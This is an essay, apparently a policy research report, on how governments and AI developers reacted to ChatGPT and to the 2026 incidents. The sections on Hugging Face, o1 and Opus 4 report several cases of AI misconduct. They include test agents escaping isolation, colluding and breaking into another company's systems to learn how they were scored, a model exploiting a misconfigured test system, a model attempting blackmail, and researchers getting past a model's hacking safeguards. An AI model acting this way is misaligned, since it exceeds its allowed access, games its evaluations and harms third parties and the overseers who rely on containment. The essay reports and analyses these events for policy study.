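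Legislators can still respond to technical evidence. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports a study in which researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others only described the think tank. Stories and expert information attracted legislators' interest about equally well. A benchmark result might do the same if a trusted organisation sent it to the right offices with an explanation, but ChatGPT reached those offices without anyone having to send it.

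### Proposals waiting for an opening

Politicians who have noticed a problem still need a solution. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) explains Kingdon's theory that policy comes out of three partly independent streams of activity. In the first, people argue about which conditions count as problems. In the second, specialists develop solutions, often long before anyone asks for them. The third is politics, which includes the public mood, lobbying and who is in office. When the three come together, a policy window opens, and people with a solution ready try to attach it to the problem of the moment.

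Some policy solutions were ready in November 2022. The Council of the EU had its section on general-purpose AI, and researchers who feared advanced AI had been writing about safeguards for years. Washington had prepared less. Schiff analysed 63 AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government had collected. Most of their proposals concerned research funding, data access or the technical workforce. The documents often mentioned ethics but seldom proposed specific measures to address it. That may be one reason Congress spent 2023 holding meetings while the European Parliament was amending a bill.

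The ideas often came from people outside politics. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 74 opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Academics wrote 31, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. The number of pieces rose from January 2023, mainly with articles about near-term risks. Eleven pieces dealt with long-term risks such as human extinction. Politicians wrote none of these, and one mathematician wrote four. The sample is small, but it illustrates how a few people can supply the arguments when a subject suddenly becomes popular.

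ChatGPT fits Kingdon's theory badly in one respect, because it arrived without an agreed problem. Italian regulators saw a breach of privacy, schools saw cheating, and the signatories of the pause letter saw a race towards systems that nobody could control. This disagreement may have helped move policy, since almost anyone with a proposal about AI could present it as an answer to ChatGPT, whereas far fewer proposals could be presented as an answer to a jump in mathematical reasoning.

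Politicians were also freer to make deals while AI was new to them. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) surveyed 129 US state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed AI laws. Neither party had a settled position on AI, so a bill's backers could present the bill as part of whichever policy area was least divisive. They could also rely on academics whom both parties trusted.

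Jacobson and colleagues infer that this room later shrank, because AI became attached to issues that already divided the parties, lobbyists became better organised, and legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones. They rely on later events because only about 2% of the legislators invited to their survey took part, and those answered before ChatGPT existed. If they are right, o1 had a weaker effect than ChatGPT partly because it came out in a more difficult political climate.

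### When attention fades

Windows close when people lose interest. The economist Anthony Downs described the process in a 1972 article on environmental policy, and called it the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

1. A problem exists and worries some experts, but the public hardly notices.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that someone can solve the problem quickly.
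3. People realise what a solution would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The issue settles at a low level of attention, with occasional revivals.

AI before ChatGPT fits the first stage of Downs's cycle well, but the later stages fit less well. Downs thought conditions were usually far worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards, as with poverty in the United States. But whatever dangers come with AI capability have grown since 2022. Public concern also hasn't faded as the cycle predicts. In Pew's surveys, it stayed close to its new level from August 2023 to June 2025.

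Each new product or incident can also bring AI back into the news. Downs allowed that public interest could revive, but he was writing about problems that stayed much the same while interest in them came and went. When a technology keeps changing, people can face a new problem before they have tired of the last one.

The cycle matters for policy because governments create institutions while it lasts. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that reorganisation of US government agencies peaked at the same time as public concern or immediately afterwards. The British and American safety institutes, both announced about a year after ChatGPT's launch, fit that pattern if concern peaked in 2023, as the surveys suggest.

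A benchmark record can also be beaten before lawmakers have time to respond to it. o1 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for a little over three months, less time than most legislatures need to pass a bill. People kept using ChatGPT, and teachers were still dealing with it when the summits were held and the laws were drafted, so a politician who wanted to act on it a year later did not have to explain what it was.

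### Does attention decide more than the timing?

The main objection to this account is that it may explain when governments acted but not what they did. On this view, ChatGPT created an opportunity for governments to act, and what they did depended on which proposals were ready and who held power.

CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a study in which Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer traced the narratives about AI in Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that they barely changed after ChatGPT. Throughout, Parliament presented AI as something that good government could control through coordinated rules. Suter and colleagues likewise found that the four legislatures kept to their own priorities. American legislators stressed defence, Singaporean legislators the economy and workers' skills, and members of the European Parliament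 ethical governance. Swiss legislators said little about AI, and most of it concerned regulation.

American policy after 2023 is even harder to explain by attention alone. Pew found almost the same level of public concern in 2025 as in 2023, but policy changed direction when Trump revoked Biden's order on AI and tried to stop states from passing their own rules.

Supporters of the attention account can reply that timing often affects the content of policy. When ChatGPT came out, the Council had just settled on weak rules for general-purpose AI, and Parliament had not yet voted. If OpenAI had launched it a year or two later, the two institutions might already have agreed on something close to the Council's text, and reopening a finished law is much harder than amending a draft. The stable stories in Parliament's documents are consistent with this, because Parliament could keep describing AI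 as governable while adding duties for foundation models that were not in the Commission's proposal.

Britain provides the best evidence for a stronger effect. In March 2023 its government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and planned no new law for the time being. By November it had hosted a summit on catastrophic risks and announced a safety institute. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) concludes that Britain changed its approach because policymakers perceived a crisis, which people around them described as a threat to humanity. The same party and prime minister were in office throughout, so a change of political control can't explain the shift.

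Even so, attention did not determine the content of the new policy. The idea that AI threatens humanity came from people who had held it for years. Attention seems to have changed which advisers the British government listened to, but it did not produce a binding law, and the government still preferred voluntary cooperation with AI companies. GPT-4 probably contributed too, because the crisis that Cheung describes followed the release of several models in late 2022 and early 2023.

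## Did the incidents and warnings of 2026 set off a bigger reaction than ChatGPT?

The main evidence that attention moves governments more than capability does is ChatGPT, a single launch whose effects are hard to separate from GPT-4's. Officials also reacted to three episodes in 2026, none of which was the launch of a popular product. In April, Anthropic held back a model because it was too good at hacking. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading developers of gambling with people's lives.

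### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview as a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic limited access to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before similar models spread.

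Anthropic had a commercial interest in making Claude Mythos Preview sound formidable, but the British government tested the model too. The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model solved expert-level hacking challenges 73% of the time. No model could complete one before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

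These results were much clearer than the institute's findings on o1 in 2024.

Within days, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the heads of the largest US banks to warn them about Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). The Federal Reserve then had no access to the model for at least three months, so it could not check the danger itself.

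A much stronger response came in June, almost by accident. On June 9, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's top investors, found a way around the safeguards and told the company. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought this up on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. By the next evening, the Commerce Department had given Anthropic a 90-minute deadline and then barred foreign nationals from using its most powerful models.

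US export rules treat giving a model to a foreign national as an export, so Anthropic took the order as an effective ban and withdrew the models. It was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

The ban lasted less than three weeks. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported on 26 June that some companies had access again. By 1 July, the White House had cleared both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a review of their hacking risks, according to *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026).

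But the government did not go back to leaving releases alone. In August the White House described to a handful of companies a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before wider release. LaCasse reported in September, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, that more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the details, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for them.

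### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

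Two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, soon unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on 23 July in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Developers would have to build a shutdown mechanism into powerful models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order its use. Unlike Lieu's 2023 resolution, which ChatGPT wrote, the bill would be binding if it passed.

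On the same day, the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. It would require the largest developers to publish risk plans, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Work on the bill began before the break-in, although the timing of its introduction suggests a second response to it. The bill came out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan had a draft framework by 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

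The break-in affected what some members of Congress wanted in the bill. In August, the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam pushed for new language on keeping models contained. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) links his push directly to the Hugging Face break-in. In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent Sam Altman 16 questions about the attack and said that his subcommittee would investigate.

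Other incidents kept the subject in the news. By late September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. OpenAI's models had also accessed or probed US and Australian government websites.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. In early September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the post went viral and that concern shifted that month from hacking to the loss of human control over AI.

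Coxon's resignation quickly drew attention in Washington. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, and people familiar with the talks told Semafor that the resignation was a large part of the motive. But aides told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026) that the bill built on one that Klobuchar and Thune had moved through committee in the previous Congress. The resignation probably added urgency to work that had already begun.

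Several other current and former employees of the two companies spoke out that week. Solender (2026) wrote in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings had "breathed new life" into existing bills. Lieu promoted his "kill switch" again and privately suggested a bipartisan committee on AI to Democratic leaders. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their own bill. Their letter cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites, so the incidents seem to have mattered more to them than the resignation.

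President Donald Trump reacted by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said companies could regulate themselves and a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

Other insiders had resigned and warned politicians before Coxon. William Saunders testified to the Senate days after o1-preview came out. He had a public platform, a personal story and two sympathetic senators, which is much of what should matter if attention drives policy, but no visible change in policy followed. Coxon's audience had more recent reasons to believe his warning, because agents had already broken into real systems and, within days of his speaking, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also called for slower development.

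### What happened to the bills

| Proposal | What it would do | First public version |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Require government testing of powerful models before release | September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Require risk plans, audits and incident reports | June 2026 draft, July bill |
| "Kill switch" bill | Require a way to shut models down and let the government order it | July 2026 |
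| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development | September 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Require government approval before the release of an advanced model | December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Put government testers inside companies and allow limits on the pace of development | December 2026 draft |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is the clearest case of a proposal written before there was a political opportunity to pass it. It dates from 29 September 2025, more than six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that any developer above a certain level of computing power would have to take part.

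Congress made slow progress on AI legislation despite having many proposals. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers by mid-September, some of them meant to help the industry grow. Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

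The calendar was one obstacle, since the House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the November elections. Senate leaders also had other priorities, and the parties had not settled on a plan. Obernolte and Trahan's bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which some safety advocates and Democrats disliked. With Trump opposed, Republicans had little reason to hurry. Several senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their party's policy lunch on 15 September, even though that was the week of the "panic" in Solender's headline.

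By the end of the month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a fairly weak measure on electricity costs as the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the elections.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, introducing a bill in September to ban superintelligence. The bill, which has not become law, would also ban systems with listed "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Sanders was still calling for the full ban in early December, when he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency".

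The proposals became stricter in the autumn. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) described three serious bills on frontier AI: the MONITOR Act, the draft SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim calls this "a remarkable shift", and the contrast with the June draft supports him.

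The SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how quickly a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim considers it the first bill to deal directly with AI that improves itself. Coxon's warning was about the same subject, so the public argument since September has probably influenced both the text of proposals and how many people support them. The influence could also have come from the companies' own calls for a slowdown.

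These bills are still far from taking effect. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Obernolte has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should help the bills there, but Trump will still be president and could veto them.

### The White House accord

Two weeks after his "hoax" post, Trump sat down with the heads of the largest AI companies and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

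1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, including whether it gets into computer systems in ways the developer did not intend.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the rest.

The accord's first layer appears to respond to the summer's incidents, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making self-regulation Washington's official answer to the incidents. The companies agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the accord was only "a start".

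Trump also signed an executive order that day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order is binding on the agencies but places no requirements on AI developers. Although it came in the middle of a safety scare, it is therefore a poor parallel to Biden's order of October 2023, and a simple count of executive orders would be misleading because it would score the two years equally.

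The accord has since become somewhat firmer. Trump announced an "AI Force" on 19 September, and by December the White House SI Force, presumably the same body under the new official name, had given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It is too early to know what the White House would do to a company that misses the deadline.

### The states and China

California produced the most binding rules. On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of frontier models, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. The legislature had passed both before Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't have caused them. Both laws take effect slowly, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029, and neither requires the kill switch that was in the vetoed SB 1047.

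Newsom signed many more technology laws that month. One requires outside child safety audits of companion chatbots, and another bars employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or fire workers. Like most of the state laws of 2024 and 2025, these have little to do with frontier models or their failures.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Florida had already asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. Both states are trying to apply existing law to a developer, and if either wins, a judge could impose binding limits on frontier development well before Congress does.

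The most prominent development abroad was the talks on AI between the United States and China. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent added that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America.

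After a summer of incidents, the two governments had an obvious reason to want a channel for dealing with them. But they also had longstanding reasons to talk about AI, and nothing they have published shows that the Hugging Face incident influenced their decision.

### 2026 beside 2023

| Level | 2023 | 2026, to early December | Larger reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Hearings, briefings for lawmakers, appeals for a world summit | A Senate inquiry, a White House meeting, talks between presidents | No comparable counts yet |
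| Proposals | The AI Act drafts, US state bills, an outline of a US licensing law | US bills on testing, approval, shutdowns and a ban | 2026 in Washington, 2023 in Europe |
| New institutions or voluntary commitments | Company commitments, the Bletchley summit, two safety institutes | The accord, the SI Force, a US–China dialogue | Similar in the US, 2023 internationally |
| Binding rules | Italy's order, Biden's reporting rule | Export controls, California's laws | Too early to tell |

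AI may well have drawn more attention in 2026 than in 2023. In 2023, many members of Congress were still learning what AI was. By September 2026, the president was attacking AI safety warnings by name, and the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" had brought Sanders together with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Voters in a poll that Transformer published in December wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. But Stanford HAI's counts of hearings and parliamentary debates don't yet cover 2026. Attention was also already higher before 2026, so the rise above trend could be smaller than in 2023 even if the total is larger.

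Proposals in Washington are clearly stronger than they were in 2023. In September of that year, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had an outline for licensing AI developers, and Blumenthal hoped to pass it before the year ended, according to *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year’s end*. It did not pass. Congress now has several fully written proposals that would let officials stop a model. But no proposal from 2026 is as close to becoming law as the EU's AI Act was by the end of 2023, when it needed only formal approval.

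The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2026 are surprisingly similar, given that only one of the two presidents wanted AI rules. Both times, the White House gathered the companies, and they promised outside checks that no law required. The 2026 accord goes further on internal oversight. In 2023, though, governments also founded two safety institutes and held the Bletchley summit. The response to the 2026 incidents has not had that kind of international reach so far, although American reporters wrote most of the available accounts and may have paid less attention to other countries.

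Binding rules are the hardest to compare. The June export controls were harsher than anything a Western government did to a frontier developer in 2023, since they took a company's best models off the market. But they didn't last as long as Italy's four-week restriction on ChatGPT or Biden's reporting rule, which stayed in force for over a year. California's audit laws may last, but they would probably exist without the events of 2026.

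The comparison is partly unfair to 2026, which has had less time. By early December, the Hugging Face break-in was between four and five months old. When the same amount of time had passed since ChatGPT's launch, in mid-April 2023, Italy had acted, state bills were accumulating and European negotiators had a plan, but the White House commitments, Biden's order, the summit and the institutes were all still to come. The proposals and commitments of 2026 came sooner after their triggers than those of 2023 did. Whether they will lead to more law depends on the next Congress and the courts.

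2023 may no longer be the peak of the policy reaction to AI. In the United States, lawmakers are proposing more in 2026 than they did in 2023 and are probably giving AI more attention, but the 2026 reaction has produced fewer new institutions and little new federal law.

### What the triggers have in common

Politicians were not reacting to a jump in public scores. The best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by only 0.8 points between GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Claude Fable 5, which still led on 1 September. Over the same period, agents attacked Hugging Face, lawmakers wrote the kill switch bill, and the conditions for September's alarm developed.

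Lawmakers could have been reacting to capabilities in unreleased models, which a public index can't measure if outsiders haven't tested them. Companies had stronger models than the ones they sold, and by late September OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Most lawmakers could not see these models either, so the models could influence them only through disclosures, accidents and people like Coxon.

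Years of capability gains also made the incidents possible. The AI Security Institute notes that two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. Agents built on those models could not have broken into a well-known technology company. Capability rose fairly steadily, and politicians reacted when some of it caused visible harm. The break-in fits Birkland's idea of a focusing event much better than ChatGPT did, because it had an identifiable victim and politicians did not have to imagine the harm.

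The reaction to Mythos Preview is harder to explain this way. Only about 50 organisations had access, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, and the model had not carried out any attacks. The news was about its capabilities, yet the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the country's top bankers. If governments responded only to products that people use, Mythos Preview should have received a few official tests and little else, as o1 did.

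This case differed from o1 in three ways. Anthropic announced the danger itself and withheld a product it could have sold, which made its warning more convincing than one issued alongside a product on sale. It also had examples that were easier to grasp than a benchmark score, such as a flaw that experts had missed for 27 years, and the Schneier post describes a "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes". Finally, the threat fell within the duties of particular officials. A bank regulator who hears that a model can break into computer networks knows whom to contact, but nobody in government had an obvious job to do when o1 got better at mathematics.

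Public attention explains the export controls less well. The decision took about a day and started with a private phone call, not public pressure. It did require a public product, since officials acted only after Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Amazon had shown that the model's safeguards could fail. Jassy had told Bessent he was worried about the hacking skills of every company's frontier models, but the controls applied only to Anthropic, which was already fighting the administration over a Pentagon contract. Measured ability may explain why the government was nervous, but it can't explain why only Anthropic's models went offline.

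## Do AI developers react to measured capability or to public attention?

AI developers' first big reaction of this period was to ChatGPT, which several of them thought technically unremarkable, and it made them less cautious. This is surprising because developers see a new model's test results before anyone else and employ people who understand them, so they should be the group most likely to react to measured capability.

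### The race to catch ChatGPT

Google had shown its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it to the public, partly out of concern for the company's reputation. Google therefore learned little from ChatGPT about what language models could do, but it was alarmed that people might use one instead of a search engine. In December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". The Times later described slides in which Google planned more than 20 new AI products for 2023, faster internal reviews of their possible harms, and a "recalibrated" level of acceptable risk.

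Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology. Bard's launch advertisement contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in one day. Bing's chatbot told a reporter that it loved him. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns but began relaxing the limit within days.

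Meta changed course even more abruptly. In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, it withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days of complaints that the model made things up. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said in January that ChatGPT was "not particularly innovative". A month later, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new product group to "turbocharge" the company's work on generative AI.

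Anthropic held back an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, partly because it feared starting a race. It released Claude in March 2023, after other companies had started one.

ChatGPT's success made governments more cautious and developers less cautious. A forecaster who averaged the two reactions on one scale might miss both. Whether a developer became more or less cautious also depended on the kind of attention. Ridicule led Meta to withdraw one language model, and three months later the popularity of another led it to build more.

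### How a test result becomes an obligation

When developers have reacted with more caution, they have mostly done so through safety frameworks, published policies that set out the safeguards required for given test results. Anthropic published one in September 2023 and OpenAI in December. Public attention was part of the reason. The British government asked leading developers for such policies before the Bletchley summit, and at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them.

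In a framework, the developer first sets a threshold, which is an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice produce a biological weapon. The developer then chooses tests that should reveal the ability and lists the safeguards it must have in place if a model crosses the threshold.

OpenAI's first framework, for example, rated each danger as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place. Since April 2025 it has used two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

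No company will let volunteers build a weapon to find out whether a chatbot helps, so companies test indirectly, using written questions, planning exercises and specialists' opinions. They often apply the safeguards when they can't rule the danger out, even if no one has shown that the model is dangerous.

### Three ratings in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's framework barely constrained the release of its first reasoning model, o1-preview. In September 2024, the company raised its risk rating for biological and similar weapons from low to medium because the model could help experts, a concern William Saunders soon brought up in the Senate. OpenAI judged that the model could not do the same for novices, who would lack the necessary laboratory skills. Medium was the highest rating that still allowed release, so OpenAI launched the model.

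OpenAI's report on the model also described a hacking exercise in which the target program failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the test system and used it to get the answer. This resembled what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, but it was smaller and harmless. OpenAI rated the model's hacking risk as low.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards for the first time. In one of Anthropic's tests, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold for these safeguards, but did not conclude that it had.

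Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check questions and answers for weapons content, and tightened the protection of the model's weights. In a study of an earlier version, its researchers found that the classifiers increased computing use by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. That is a real cost for a company that sells millions of answers, but Anthropic did not announce any delay.

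Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as its first "High" model for biology. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, and called the decision precautionary. OpenAI added two layers of monitoring and offered $25,000 to anyone who found a single prompt that got past the agent's biological safeguards. The system might also block legitimate questions from biologists. Again, OpenAI launched the product with safeguards and announced no delay.

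No public outcry about chatbots and biology preceded either decision. The best-known story about Claude Opus 4 came from a different test, in which it tried to blackmail a fictional engineer, and the press reported that after the launch. These two cases are good evidence that developers can respond to test results when hardly anyone else is paying attention, at least when the response doesn't stop them from selling the product.

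### OpenAI's first pause

In the second half of 2026 the responses began to cost time.

| Announced | Developer | Step | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Two-week pause in some training | Two weeks, plus its largest planned run on hold |
| 12 September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Access for outside evaluators | Small so far |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Second training pause | An abandoned training run |
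| 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | A launch planned for October |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Delay to its next model | At least six weeks |

The break-in at Hugging Face and an unreleased OpenAI model called Astra triggered the August pause. OpenAI flagged Astra on 7 August because it might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at that threshold can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra played no part in the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

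OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives enough detail to match some of the steps to their triggers. In response to the break-in, the company immediately stopped research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. After the test results came in, it required its strictest security for all work on Astra and monitored the model whenever it used tools. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release is harder to attribute to one trigger, because OpenAI gave both as reasons.

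OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Fortune (2026) noted that the company's framework had already committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold. OpenAI had an interest in giving this explanation, since following a rule looks better than reacting to an accident. But the framework had also been in force in July, when OpenAI was not monitoring all the runs in which models used tools. The break-in exposed a gap that no threshold had covered. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes as part of a broader tightening of standards.

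OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checks, an expense the company could not easily afford. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported that OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a single quarter, and that investors were disappointed by how far its revenue lagged behind Anthropic's. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell a "safety pause" from a training run that had gone badly, and the same article relays a suspicion from online commenters that such pauses could become a standard excuse for bad runs.

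On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that it had rated Astra Critical, the most dangerous category it recognises. Within about a week it was rolling the model out as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards. The result changed how OpenAI released the model and delayed the release by weeks at most.

### The pledges of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of models. The second was that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", which he thought could do catastrophic damage if its members were more capable. He asked all developers to act as though the Hugging Face incident had happened to them.

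He proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first. Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and also promised access for outside evaluators (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. Within nine hours, the four biggest developers had backed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

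Both of Amodei's reasons were weeks old by then, but Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had made AI safety a national story that same week. Berkowitz thought the essay was not necessarily a direct response. The timing still suggests that public pressure influenced when the companies spoke, and perhaps how many joined in.

OpenAI was already using the word "pacing" in August, before the panic, echoing a public letter from safety experts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also warned that developers might need to slow down as AI took over more research and became harder to monitor. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported this on 9 September, and Fortune (2026) had covered two OpenAI posts on pace and risk the day before.

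Amodei also explained why he had not wanted the slowdown that the pause letter proposed in 2023. He wrote that developers would not have known what to do with the extra time because the models could not yet act as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is based on capability and is reasonable, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, which was launching its first chatbot the month the letter came out. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic's hands.

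Companies hurried in 2023 in response to a rival's product. When a rival made a promise in September 2026, they made the same promise, which was much easier than stopping.

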